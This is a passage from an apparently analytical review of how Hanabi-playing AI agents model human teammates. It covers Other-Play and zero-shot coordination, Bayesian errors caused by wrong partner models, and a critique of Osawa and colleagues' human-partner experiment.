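The methods' self-play scores are within 0.16 points of each other, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Self-play scores are therefore almost useless for predicting which of these methods will play better with a new partner.

Handwritten programs have the same weakness. SmartBot, for example, interprets its partners' moves as if the partners were also SmartBot. When they aren't, according to Bard and colleagues, it can rule out every possible identity for one of its cards, because each one conflicts with something a partner did.

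### Why a wrong model is safer in chess than in Hanabi

Some of the best-known game programs succeeded without an accurate model of the other player. In chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *v* be a player's average result if both sides play optimally. A player with an optimal policy will get at least *v* on average against any opponent, because even the best possible opponent can't push the average below *v*.

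In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this player misses the chance to win every round, but being wrong about the opponent doesn't cause any losses on average. Games like this can have several optimal policies, and it makes no difference which one each side picks.

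When both players share a reward, the teammate's mistakes hurt the agent, and so does a mere difference in habits. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that have to avoid a collision. They succeed if both swerve left or both swerve right. Robots from separate training runs will crash half the time, even though each is playing its part in an optimal policy.

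An agent could still prepare for the worst possible teammate, but the guarantee would be almost worthless. Suppose two strangers each pick one of ten levers and get a point if they pick the same one. Choosing at random earns 0.1 points on average whatever the other person does, and no policy can guarantee more. In Hanabi, a partner who keeps playing unknown cards will soon use up the team's allowed mistakes and bring the official score to zero, and the agent cannot prevent this.

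To do any better, an agent has to guess what its teammate will do. Assuming that the teammate runs the same algorithm is one such guess, and in a cooperative game nothing limits the loss if it is wrong.

### From a shared policy to a shared training method

Hu and colleagues tried to assume less. They imagine several designers who will build agents separately and can't coordinate on how the agents will play, and ask which learning rule the designers should agree on. This is the problem of *zero-shot coordination*, which means playing well with a new partner from the first game.

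They propose Other-Play and illustrate it with another version of the lever game. One lever is worth 0.9 points if both players choose it, and each of the other nine is worth 1. The nine look identical and have no agreed names. An agent trained in self-play will settle on one of the nine at random, so two such agents from separate runs will match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that two agents can reliably identify without having played together.

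In general, the method looks for the policy π that maximises the average score

E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where *J* is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colours around. If "blue" tells a partner to play the first card, the message will get lost when the partner sees the blue cards as yellow, so the agents learn not to rely on such signals.

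The agent still needs its partner to come from the same training method, though not to have the same policy. In the lever game, two Other-Play agents get 0.9 points, but an Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent gets nothing, because self-play agents never choose the 0.9 lever. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a self-play agent would be to pick one of the nine other levers at random. Other-Play is therefore the right choice for someone who expects the partner to have used it too.

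Agents trained with the same method may still learn different conventions. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't disrupt that convention, nor would it disrupt one in which any colour means "play your first card". If two such conventions score equally well, Other-Play doesn't favour either, so separate training runs can end up with different ones.

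Treutlein and colleagues show that this is a flaw in the original optimality argument, which assumes there is only one best policy. They suspect it explains much of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play. They also prove that the method becomes optimal if all designers use the same rule for breaking ties, but such a rule would be an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They propose that designers should be able to share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds.

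That is closer to the situation with a human partner, who has never run any of these training methods. Hu and colleagues found that their Other-Play agent scored higher with people than a self-play agent did. This suggests that people also avoid some arbitrary signals, but it doesn't show that they reason as the agent does.

### Using oneself as the model

If a person shares neither the agent's policy nor its training, the best remaining defence of the same-algorithm assumption may be that people predict each other in a similar way. This is the central claim of *simulation theory* in the philosophy of mind, which Robert Gordon proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed in the following decades. Goldman's version is especially close to Osawa's procedure. To predict what you will do, I imagine having your beliefs and desires, decide what to do without acting on it, and attribute that decision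 to you.

Assuming that you reason as I do is attractive because I don't need a theory of how people decide. My brain already makes decisions, so I can use it as a working model of yours. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that people predict each other from a body of knowledge about how minds work, much as they might predict the weather.

This only partly justifies Osawa's program. Simulation works well for people to the extent that they are alike, and two people have a great deal in common before they play. The program is a list of five rules that shares very little with a person beyond the game itself, so it has the convenience of simulation but lacks the similarity that makes simulation accurate.

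Even between people, simulation tends to project the simulator's own traits onto others. For example, someone who knows the answer to a question will overestimate how many others know it. Goldman accepted that people make such errors and took them as evidence that people do simulate. Critics of the theory, including Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, pointed to a different kind of error. Shoppers who choose between identical pairs of stockings tend to take the pair on the far right, yet hardly anyone predicts this. The critics argued that if we used our own decision-making to predict others, we should predict this choice correctly. Defenders replied that people had imagined the situation wrongly, which in this report's terms would be a failure of observation simulation, not of behaviour simulation.

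Gordon saw the danger of projection from the start. He distinguished between predicting what *I* would do in your position and predicting what *you* will do in it, and thought the second requires adjusting for the ways we differ. Osawa's program can make only the first kind of prediction, because it has no decision rule other than its own.

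## How a wrong model of a human becomes a wrong belief

Mispredicting a person's action does little harm by itself. An agent does more harm when it uses its wrong model of the person to infer its own hidden cards from what the person did, and then plays or discards based on a wrong belief.

### What counts as a modelling error

For every hand *h* the agent might hold, the person has some probability of taking action *a*, and the agent's model has its own figure for that probability:

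Person: *p*(*a* | *h*) = π(*a* | *o*(*h*))

Agent's model: *q*(*a* | *h*) = π̂(*a* | *ô*(*h*))

Here *o*(*h*) is what the person sees and knows when the agent holds *h*, and π is the person's policy. *ô* and π̂ are the agent's versions of *o* and π. The model is wrong if *p* and *q* differ for any hand the agent considers possible. A wrong *ô* is a failure of observation simulation, and a wrong π̂ is a failure of behaviour simulation.

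The definition compares probabilities because a single surprising action doesn't prove a model wrong. If the model gives an action a 10% chance and the person takes it, the model may still be correct.

Some modelling errors are harmless. When the agent compares two hands it might hold, it multiplies their prior odds by a ratio:

P(*h*₁ | *a*) / P(*h*₂ | *a*) = [P(*h*₁) / P(*h*₂)] × [*q*(*a* | *h*₁) / *q*(*a* | *h*₂)]

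An error in the model distorts the agent's belief when its proportional size depends on the hidden cards. If the model makes an action half as likely as it really is for both possible hands, the ratio of the two probabilities is still right, and so is the agent's belief. Similarly, if a person gives fewer hints than the agent expects, but by the same proportion whatever the agent holds, the agent will misjudge how often hints come but still interpret each one correctly.

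The table gives six sources of error, with an invented Hanabi example of each.

| Source | Example | Which simulation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice rule | The agent would always point out a playable card first. The person first points out a 5, so that the agent won't discard it. | Behaviour |
| Different convention | The person says "red" about two cards to mean "play the newer one". The agent attaches no meaning to which card is newer. | Behaviour |
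| Forgotten or unnoticed hint | The person forgets that one of their cards is a playable 1, and gives a hint instead of playing it. | Observation |
| Different depth of reasoning | The agent passes over one of the person's cards and expects them to conclude that it isn't playable. The person draws no conclusion. | Behaviour |
| Different attitude to risk | The agent would play a card that has one chance in three of fitting. The person waits for another hint. | Behaviour |
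| Slip | The person means to hint "2" and clicks "3". | Behaviour |

A difference in depth of reasoning is hard to classify as purely a difference in behaviour or in knowledge. The person in the example has the same record of the game as the agent but draws fewer conclusions from it, which is a difference in behaviour. However, the conclusions a player draws on one turn are part of what that player knows on the next, so an agent that misjudges how deeply the person reasons will soon misjudge what the person knows too.

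*Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation*, by Osawa and colleagues, puts attitudes to risk into numbers. Under its rule, a player plays a card if the chance of success is at least 30% when the team has made no mistakes, 40% after one and 60% after two. In their example, a player holds a 2 that could be the red 2, which would fit, or either of two green 2s, which would not. The chance of success is one in three, so the player plays the card only if the team has made no mistakes. A partner who insists on certainty would keep it even then.

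### Losing track of what the other player can see

Besides forgetting things, people sometimes fail to use what they know. For example, adults sometimes act as if another person can see an object even though they know that person can't. Psychologists have studied this failure in detail.

In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Keysar, Barr and colleagues sat a volunteer and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots holding small objects. Some slots were blocked on the director's side. The director, secretly a research assistant with a script, told the volunteer which objects to move. In one layout the volunteer could see three candles and the director only the two larger ones, so by "the small candle" the director had to mean the smaller of those two. Volunteers still reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials, and usually went on to move it. They never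 did so when the hidden slot held something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. Eye tracking showed that they also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object when the hidden one fitted the description.

Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment to rule out the possibility that the volunteers had lost track of which slots were blocked. This time, 40 people themselves hid the objects from the director, and they still reached for the hidden object in 20% of the trials.

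In a follow-up study, *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) concluded that adults can reason about other minds in sophisticated ways but do not reliably use this ability to interpret what others do. In that study, 71% of participants tried to move a hidden object at least once in four opportunities, according to *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016).

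Hawkins and Goodman think these results are weaker evidence about perspective-taking than they seem. They cite an objection by Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus that the hidden object often fitted the director's words better than the visible one. "The tape", for instance, suits a hidden roll of sticky tape better than a visible cassette. Hawkins and Goodman add that real speakers who know some slots are hidden from them would be more specific than the script.

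Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, tested this with 116 pairs of people who played online by text chat. Listeners went for the hidden object in 51% of the test trials when the director's critical instructions came from the original script, and in 20% when directors could write what they liked. These directors wrote things like "the clear audio cassette tape", though they could see only one object that anyone would call a tape. Across both groups, errors fell from 43% on the first test trial to 30% on the fourth.

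Hawkins and colleagues conclude that people share the work of avoiding misunderstandings. Listeners save effort by assuming the speaker is being careful, and try harder once they notice otherwise. This accounts well for the drop in errors, but choosing a roll of tape the director didn't know about is still an error, whatever the listener expected of the director's wording. Most of the errors that remained with free speakers came from three of the eight sets of objects. One set had two hairbrushes so alike that extra detail rarely helped.

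None of these people were playing Hanabi, so the percentages don't carry over, but Hanabi players need the same skill on every turn. Suppose the blue stack stands at 3 and a person sees a blue 4 in the agent's hand. The person hints "4", forgetting that the agent can't see the card's colour, and thinks the message is obvious. An agent that models the person as a careful partner will reason that anyone who wanted the card played would have named its colour, so it may keep the card. The agent correctly works out which cards the person can see, but is wrong about what the person thinks the agent can see.

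### From a wrong model to a wrong probability

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Going by literal information, one of the agent's cards has a 0.3 chance of being playable. The person then hints about it. (For simplicity, the colour or number in the hint doesn't change the 0.3.) The agent's own rule is to hint about a card whenever it is playable and never otherwise, so it calculates:

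0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1

The agent is now certain that it can play the card. But this person hints about a playable card with probability 0.9 and about an unplayable one with probability 0.3, perhaps to save a 5 or to help the agent plan ahead. The right calculation is:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

The hint raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.56, but the agent that simulated the person raised its estimate to 1, which was 0.44 too high. An agent that ignored the person's reasons would have been closer, because it would have stayed at 0.3, which is 0.26 too low. If the simulating agent keeps playing cards like this one, it will fail 44% of the time and reach the third mistake after about seven plays on average.

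An obvious repair is to let the model make mistakes. Suppose the agent now assumes that the person follows the agent's rule 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of ten possible actions at random. Each action gets an extra 2%, so the model gives the hint a probability of 0.82 if the card is playable and 0.02 if it isn't:

0.3 × 0.82 / (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 0.95

The agent is still almost certain. It assumes the person departs from the agent's rule a fifth of the time, but it spreads those departures evenly over all possible moves, including absurd ones that people almost never make. It therefore gives only a 2% probability to a hint about an unplayable card. This person has good reasons to give such hints and does so 15 times as often as the agent expects.

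More noise would bring the probability down. To get to 0.56, the agent would have to assume that the person acts at random 83% of the time. That ruins a different inference, about what it means when the person does *not* hint about the card:

| Agent's model of the person | Chance the card is playable after a hint | Chance after no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 56% | 6% |
| Agent's own rule | 100% | 0% |
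| Own rule with 20% noise | 95% | 7% |
| Own rule with 83% noise | 56% | 26% |

This person hints about nine in ten playable cards, so a missing hint is strong evidence that the card isn't playable. An agent that models the person as mostly random can't use that evidence. If the agent assumes 20% noise, it interprets silence well but hints badly. If it assumes 83%, it interprets hints well but silence badly. No level of uniform noise lets it interpret both well, because the person's departures from the rule are nearly all in one direction.

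People seem to handle this better with faulty language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ryskin and colleagues (2018) asked readers to correct sentences presented as transcripts of someone's speech. One group had seen many sentences in which words had swapped places, and the other had seen a mixture of errors. The first group was more likely to correct "the oven cleaned the grandmother" by putting the grandmother first. The readers had learned which kind of mistake to expect from the source as well as how often to expect one.

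Of the six sources in the table, uniform noise is a fair model only of slips, since a wrong click has little to do with what the agent is holding. The other five make particular actions more or less likely in particular situations.

### Actions that the agent's rule never produces

Uniform noise has one benefit, which is that it gives every action a nonzero probability. Without it, a single unexpected action can make the agent permanently rule out the truth.

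Suppose an agent has narrowed its hand down to three possibilities, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first is its real hand, which contains a playable card. The person sees that card but decides to warn the agent about a 5 first. The agent's own rule would have been to point out the playable card, so the agent rules out the real hand. The other two hands both contain the 5 and nothing playable, so they fit the hint. The agent rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, which raises them to 0.75 and 0.25.

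The mistake has made the agent more confident. Its best guess has gone from a correct one with a probability of 0.6 to a wrong one with a probability of 0.75. Later evidence can't repair this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the new likelihood, so the real hand's probability stays at zero. The agent also can't detect the error from its own calculations, because deleting the real hand looks the same there as deleting a false one.

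Other actions conflict with *every* hand the agent might hold. The first rule in Osawa's list is to play a card that the player knows is playable. Suppose the person knows they hold a playable 1, but instead hints about an important card to stop the agent from discarding it. The agent simulates the person for each hand it might hold and predicts "play the 1" every time, because that rule comes before any rule that looks at the partner's cards. The hint matches none of these predictions, so the agent rules out every hand, and Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero.

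If the program's model of the person rules out every possible hand, the program needs a separate instruction for what to do next. It could, for example, ignore the person's action and go back to literal information. This loses whatever the person meant by the hint, but the program can at least tell that its model has failed. Ruling out only the real hand is more dangerous, because the program continues with the false hands that are left.

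How long a wrong deletion lasts depends on how the program stores its beliefs. Osawa's program looks back only one move, so it restores a wrongly deleted hand the next time it lists the possible hands. Programs that update a running belief after each move, as the search method of Lerer and colleagues does, make better use of a partner they model correctly, but if the model is wrong, they keep each wrong deletion until the game ends.

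### More evidence for a false model

A long enough series of observations usually corrects the agent if its model includes noise and the truth is among the candidates. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens when none of the candidates is true.

Suppose that the agent sees many independent actions in the same kind of situation. The person takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and a candidate model gives it probability *q*(*a*). The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

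*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) × log[*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

The sum runs over all the actions. It is zero if the model is exactly right, and grows as the model gives less probability to actions the person often takes. Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, Bayesian updating eventually puts all its probability on the candidate model with the smallest divergence. The agent becomes practically certain of that model, even though it is false.

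Suppose an agent has models of only two kinds of partner: a strict one who hints about an unplayable card 5% of the time, and a loose one who does so 60% of the time. The person's real rate is 30%, as before. The divergence is 0.32 for the strict model and 0.18 for the loose one, so the agent will favour the loose model in the long run. If the agent starts with even odds and the person hints in 15 out of 50 such situations, the odds in favour of the loose model become about 1,100 to 1.

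An agent that is sure of the loose model can still be wrong about its cards. Suppose the person hints at playable cards 90% of the time, and both models have this rate right. After a hint, the loose model gives the card from the earlier example a 39% chance of being playable. The correct figure is 56%, and the strict model would have given 89%. The agent has gone from trusting hints too much to trusting them too little, and further evidence will only make it surer of the wrong figure. If the two models had been equally far from the truth, the agent might never have settled on either, and could have swung between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

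The same thing can happen when the candidates are hands and the policy is fixed. If a card stays in the agent's hand for many turns while the person acts around it, the agent will tend to favour whichever hand makes the person's actions look most like what the agent would have done, and that hand may not be the real one. Berk's result is only a rough guide here, because a game of Hanabi is short and the situation changes with every card drawn. But it shows that extra evidence can't be relied on to fix a false model, and may just make the agent more confident.

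### Misreading in both directions

The agent interprets the person's actions, but it also has to choose actions for the person to interpret. If it assumes that the person reasons as it does, it will choose hints based on how it would interpret them itself. The same wrong model then causes errors in how each interprets the other's actions.

Wu and Cai describe a similar link in conversation. They propose that people keep one model of the person they are talking to, and use it both to interpret what that person says and to decide how to phrase things for them. The studies they review also suggest that people adjust this model to the partner. When people consider a partner less competent, they rely less on the partner's exact words when listening and try harder to be clear when speaking. In one study, people reused a computer's words more often when a start-up screen presented it as a basic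 system than when it was presented as an advanced one.

If people do the same in Hanabi, someone who thinks the program is a weak player will give it unusually full hints and infer little from its hints. The program would predict neither behavior, because it models the person as a copy of itself.

Simulated games give an idea of how much scores fall when two partners misread each other. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* introduced a program that takes hints as requests to act. The paper reports that in 10,000 games per pairing, two copies of this program averaged 17.1 points, two copies of Osawa's deterministic program averaged 12.8, and one of each averaged 6.9. Osawa's program sometimes gives random hints, which the intentional program took for requests. The intentional program's hints often left Osawa's program without the certainty it needs to play a card.

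When the teammate is a person, the misunderstanding may also go unnoticed for a while. Keysar (2007), in *Communication and miscommunication*, argues that speakers tend to overestimate how often listeners have understood them. A person who believes a hint was understood has no reason to repeat it.

This last invented example covers one hint and the two turns after it. The red and green stacks are at 1, the blue stack is at 2, and the others are empty. The agent treats a hint about a single card as a request to play it, and would play the card immediately unless it had something more urgent to do.

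The agent sees that the only red card in the person's hand is a 2, and hints "red". The person doesn't share the agent's convention, so they take the hint as a description and decide to wait until they know the number.

On the next turn, the person has hint tokens to spare and nothing they are sure they can play. They hint "3" about the agent's green 3, thinking that it will be useful to know later. The agent had expected them to play the red card, so it asks why they might have given a hint instead. Only a blue 3 would fit on the stacks now. The agent can't see any 3s, which means that its card is blue with a probability of 2 in 10. By its own rule, it would put off a requested play half the time to point out a playable 3, but only 2% of the time to point out any other 3. It therefore calculates:

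0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.86

The person would have given this hint just as readily about any 3, so the right answer is still 0.2.

On the next turn, the agent plays the card, believing it is a blue 3. The team has now made a mistake, lost one of its two green 3s and spent two hint tokens, and the red 2 is still in the person's hand. The agent's error began with the person's misreading two turns earlier. When the person didn't play the red card, the agent looked for an explanation in its own hand, because its model didn't allow for a partner who hadn't understood the request. The person, meanwhile, has seen the agent play a card it could not have identified, and may reasonably conclude that the agent tends to guess.

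## What happened when the simulated teammate was a person

*Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk* reports the test with human partners. The self-estimating program identified its own cards correctly 63% of the time when it played with a person, compared with 84% when it played with a copy of itself.

### Twelve beginners and three kinds of teammate

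Twelve men took part, all students in their twenties who had never played Hanabi. Each of them played with three kinds of teammate:

- the self-estimating program (condition S)
- the deterministic program, which acts only on what it knows for certain (condition D)
- another person (condition H)

The players sat in separate rooms and used a computer interface. Each played one game in every condition, then repeated the conditions in the same order, for six games in total. Osawa and colleagues prepared six decks so that nobody played with the same deck twice, and they varied the order of the teammates between players so that practice would not favour one condition. After each game, the player answered seven questions about the teammate and five about the game, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also filmed the players, timed their turns and interviewed them at the end.

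The researchers predicted that people would be more likely to feel that the self-estimating program had a will of its own, while the deterministic program would seem more familiar with games. They also predicted that if self-estimation succeeded often, people would find the self-estimating program friendlier, wiser and easier to communicate with than the deterministic one, and the score would rise.

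Twelve people each played two games with the self-estimating program, for a total of 24. The researchers dropped one game because it contained no plays from which to judge the estimates, leaving 23.

### More wrong guesses with people

For comparison, Osawa and colleagues simulated 100 games between copies of the program. The program made about as many estimates per game with people (5.6) as with copies (5.2), but its accuracy fell from 84% with copies to 63% with people, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 32 percentage points for the fall. That calculation treats the 23 games with people as independent, though they were not quite, since most players contributed two.

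Copies of the program still got 16% of their estimates wrong. Some of these errors would occur even with a perfect model of the partner. For example, if a card has only two candidates and the likelier one is only just 1.8 times as likely as the other, the minimum required, the other is right 36% of the time. With people, the share of wrong estimates rose to 37%.

The program played an average of 3.7 cards a game based on an estimate, and 63% of these plays succeeded. The estimates were also 63% accurate, but this is a coincidence, because a play can succeed even when the estimate is wrong. For example, the play still succeeds if the program mistakes a blue 1 for a green 1 while both stacks are empty.

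Multiplying 3.7 plays by the 37% that failed gives about 1.4 mistakes a game, nearly half of the three that end it. This figure is rough because the 63% success rate is averaged over games, not cards. The deterministic program avoids all of these mistakes.

### A hint about a hand of 5s

The extra errors occurred because the program misjudged its cards when a person did something that the simulated partner would not have done. The interviews suggested this cause, and the game records confirmed it.

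In one example from Osawa and colleagues, the program held only 5s, and cards numbered 1 and 2 were already in the discard pile. The person gave a hint about a 5. The program took this to mean the card was playable, and played it.

The case is described in only a few lines, but an invented example shows how the program's rules could lead to it. In a hand of five 5s, every card has a different colour. The hint "5" would touch all of them, and a colour hint would touch exactly one. A person who wants to give a hint therefore has to hint about a 5.

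Suppose the person says "green". The green stack stands at 2, and the other green 1s and 2s are in the discard pile, so the card must be a green 3, 4 or 5. The program can't see any of these elsewhere, and we can assume that the other four cards gave the partner nothing useful to point out. By the program's own rules, a partner who saw a green 3 would certainly hint about it, and would name the colour half the time. A partner who saw a green 4 or 5 would hint at random, and would pick this card and name its colour one time in ten. That gives the following weights:

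| Card | Unseen copies | Chance of this hint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Green 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Green 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The program gives the green 3 five times the weight of the next candidate, so it plays the card. The play is a mistake, and the team loses its only green 5.

The discarded 1s and 2s probably matter because the 2021 program also expects its partner to point out useless cards. If some green 1s had still been unaccounted for, the hint could have meant that the card was safe to throw away. With the low cards gone, the hint had a purpose only if it was a request to play the card.

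A copy of the program could cause the same error, since it also gives a random hint when it has nothing useful to say. This may explain some of the 16% of estimates that were wrong between copies. People would cause the error more often if they gave such hints when a copy would have played or discarded a card, as a beginner nervous about discarding might well do.

The researchers did not count how many errors fit this pattern, so there is no way to tell how many came from people following a different rule and how many from people who had, for instance, forgotten a hint.

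### Keeping the games that went well

Since the partner was now a person, Osawa and colleagues limited their analysis to games in which simulating the partner "would have a high probability of success". They chose these games after play had ended, keeping a game if at least half of the cards that the program had played based on an estimate turned out to fit. Of the 23 games, 17 met this condition, and they called this group S′.

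| Condition | Games | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S′ (self-estimating program, selected games) | 17 | 19.76 | 0.64 |
| D (deterministic program) | 23 | 17.70 | 1.8 |
| H (another person) | 23 | 17.61 | 4.0 |

The self-estimating program's apparent lead of about two points over both the deterministic program (D) and a human partner (H) is based on comparing its better games with what appear to be all the games in the other conditions. The means for D and H fit whole-number scores over 23 games but not over 17.

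The article gives no mean for all 23 games with the self-estimating program. That mean would equal the deterministic program's if the six rejected games averaged about 11.8 points. An average that low is quite possible, because most of the program's estimated plays failed in those games, and three mistakes end a game early. If games that ended this way scored zero, as the official rule requires, the mean for all 23 could be much lower.

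Even with the selection, Osawa and colleagues found no significant difference in score between the two programs. This is a little surprising, because comparing only S′ with D, using the standard deviations in the table, gives a highly significant difference. The difference falls just short of significance if the test pools the spread of all three conditions and corrects for three comparisons, because scores varied so much when two people played together. The standard deviation of 0.64 is also suspiciously small, since it would put nearly every selected game within about a point of the mean. It may be a standard error reported as a standard deviation by mistake.

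In an earlier report, *Increasing Agent's Impression with Estimation of Other's Viewpoint*, Kato and Osawa (2018) compared games people played with two programs, one of which filled in missing information from its partner's behaviour. They were blunter about the score, concluding that this ability did not help it, though people had a good impression of the program when it filled in the information properly. Kato also worked on the self-estimation experiment in the 2021 article, which builds on the pair's 2018 conference work. The two reports may well describe the same games, so the earlier one shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

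The 2021 article nevertheless concludes that accurate self-estimation raised scores, because in games with the self-estimating program, the share of estimated plays that succeeded correlated with the score at 0.662 (p < 0.01). But every successful play adds a point and every failed one brings the end of the game closer, so the two figures would correlate even if the program would have scored just as well without self-estimation. A partner who gives clear hints would also raise both. Testing whether self-estimation helps requires comparing all of the self-estimating program's games with all of the deterministic program's, and that comparison showed no significant gain.

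### How selection can create a success

Choosing games by their results can make a method look as if it works well with certain partners when it works equally well with all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the program plays exactly four cards on estimates in every game, and that each play has a 63% chance of success whoever the partner is. By construction, the program models no partner better than any other. The number of successful plays then varies by luck alone:

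| Successful plays out of four | Share of games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 12.8% |
| 2 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 37.0% |
| 4 | 15.8% |

Keeping only the games with at least two successes removes the first two rows, about 15% of games. The success rate in the remaining games is

(2 × 0.326 + 3 × 0.370 + 4 × 0.158) / (4 × 0.854) ≈ 0.70

The rate has risen from 63% to 70%, although neither the program nor its partners have changed. In the next game with any of these partners, it would be 63% again.

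The number of estimated plays varied between real games. If we assume it ranged evenly from one to seven and keep the chance of success at 63%, luck alone would put 77% of games above the cut-off. That is about 18 of the 23 games, and Osawa and colleagues kept 17. Their split is close to what we'd expect if the program had simulated everyone equally well.

Some partnerships may still have been better than others, not just luckier, because the success rates had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the real games, compared with 29 in this second example. But the cut-off can't distinguish a person the program predicted well from one with whom it was lucky. Nobody can apply it until the game is over, so it can't help anyone decide in advance whether to trust an estimate.

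The design would have allowed a fairer test. Each person played with the self-estimating program twice, so the researchers could have picked the people it did well with in the first game and looked only at their second game. If the program simulated some people better than others, its advantage with those people should have carried over to the second game. But with only twelve people, this test could have detected only a large effect.

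### What people thought of the program

Osawa and colleagues compared questionnaire ratings from the 17 selected games with ratings from 17 games the same participants played in each of the other conditions. The table gives the differences in average rating for six of the seven questions about the teammate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Did the player feel that the teammate ... | S′ minus D | S′ minus H | D minus H |
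|---|---|---|---|
| had its own will | +0.62 | −0.97 | −1.59* |
| was friendly | +0.94* | −0.09 | −1.03* |
| considered the player's actions | +0.91* | −0.35 | −1.26* |
| was wise | +1.06* | −0.24 | −1.29* |
| acted as the player intended | +1.12* | −0.09 | −1.21* |
| had intentions the player could see | +0.94 | +0.12 | −0.82 |

In these games, people rated the self-estimating program about a point higher than the deterministic one on four of the questions. They rated the two almost the same on the remaining question, about familiarity with games. The difference in perceived will was not significant either, so neither part of the first prediction was supported.

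The researchers found no significant differences between the selected games and the games with a human partner, and they conclude that people found the program as likeable and intelligent as a person. This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because with so few games a sizeable difference can fail to reach significance. People rated the human partner almost a full point higher on having a will of its own, and that difference was significant when the analysis included all 23 games. The researchers report no significant differences between the two programs in the full set.

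Selecting the S′ games is less of a problem here than it is for the scores, because the second prediction was about games in which self-estimation succeeded. These games can support the claim that people liked the program better than one that didn't guess when most of its guesses were right, but not the claim that adding self-estimation makes people like a program better, because adding it also produces games in which the program guesses badly.

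Other evidence doesn't depend on the cut-off. Across the games with the self-estimating program, the share of estimated plays that succeeded correlated with all seven ratings of the teammate, from 0.46 for familiarity with games to 0.67 for wisdom. The published p-values match 24 games, so this analysis may have included the dropped game. The success share correlated more weakly with the five ratings of the game, and only satisfaction with the result came close to significance.

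People rated the deterministic program lower even though it plays only cards it is sure of, so avoiding mistakes alone doesn't explain their ratings. They may have enjoyed seeing a partner act on a hint that wasn't fully explicit. But the selected games also had higher scores, and players may think better of a teammate after a good result, whatever the cause.

Two other experiments in the same article give reason to be careful with such ratings. In one, 20 students played with two versions of the deterministic program that followed the same rules. One version always paused for the same time, while the other paused longer before a random hint or discard. The average scores were 16.1 and 16.3. The eight students who noticed the difference in timing rated the version with varied pauses as cleverer, at 4.88 against 3.75. Eight of the other twelve described differences in how the two versions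 played, although there were none. If pauses alone can make a program seem cleverer, a high rating for wisdom is weak evidence that it has understood its partner.

The other experiment tested whether people prefer a partner who resembles them, which could help decide whether a program should adopt its partner's habits. Thirty students played with two versions of the program, one more willing to take risks than the other, and answered questions about their own appetite for risk and their optimism. The two versions scored almost the same, at 15.48 and 15.43. None of the students' seven ratings of the programs was significantly related to their appetite for risk, and only one was significantly related to optimism. More optimistic students found the risk-taking version more predictable (a correlation of 0.37, p = 0.04). If the fourteen tests were independent, there was about a 50% chance of getting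 at least one such result by luck. Osawa and colleagues say future work should check that it wasn't a fluke.

### Using the person's thinking time as a warning

An agent needs some sign during the game that its model fits the person. Osawa's group tried using the time the person takes to decide.

Saito, Kato and Osawa (2018), in *Development and evaluation of the game agent to add opponent thinking time*, hypothesized that a person's thinking time reflects how well they understand the program's strategy. If so, a program that adjusts its strictness to the length of each pause should guess freely with partners who follow its reasoning and cautiously with those who don't.

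They report that the hypothesis was sound, but neither scores nor accuracy improved significantly. The adjustment also made the program seem less experienced and less purposeful to its human teammates.

In *Development and evaluation of the game agent to change confidence of estimating*, Sato and Osawa (2019) describe a similar program, which made estimates more often with good Hanabi players than the conventional program did. (Sato is the Saito of the 2018 paper, whose English record spells the name differently.) The program was therefore responding to differences between people, roughly as its designers intended. Again, neither the score nor the success rate changed significantly, and this time there was no effect on people's impressions either.

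One possible reason is that the adjustment comes too late in the procedure. The program still simulates the person with its own rules, and thinking time only changes how far ahead the leading identity must be at the end. In the example with the hand of 5s, the green 3 was ahead by five to one, so raising the threshold from 1.8 to 2.5, or even 4, would not have stopped the program from playing it. A stricter threshold filters out narrow leads, but a wrong model of the person can give the wrong card a wide lead.

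In 2021, Osawa and colleagues suggested a different remedy, building a behaviour model that resembles how people choose their actions. That would change the simulation itself, so the hint about the 5 would count less in favour of a green 3.

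## Replacing the agent's own rule with a model of people

Osawa and colleagues suggested in 2021 that an agent should simulate its teammate with a more human-like model of behaviour. Other researchers had already built several such models. Some wrote theirs by hand from a theory of how people communicate, while others trained a program to predict what people had done in recorded games.

### Predicting how a person will read a hint

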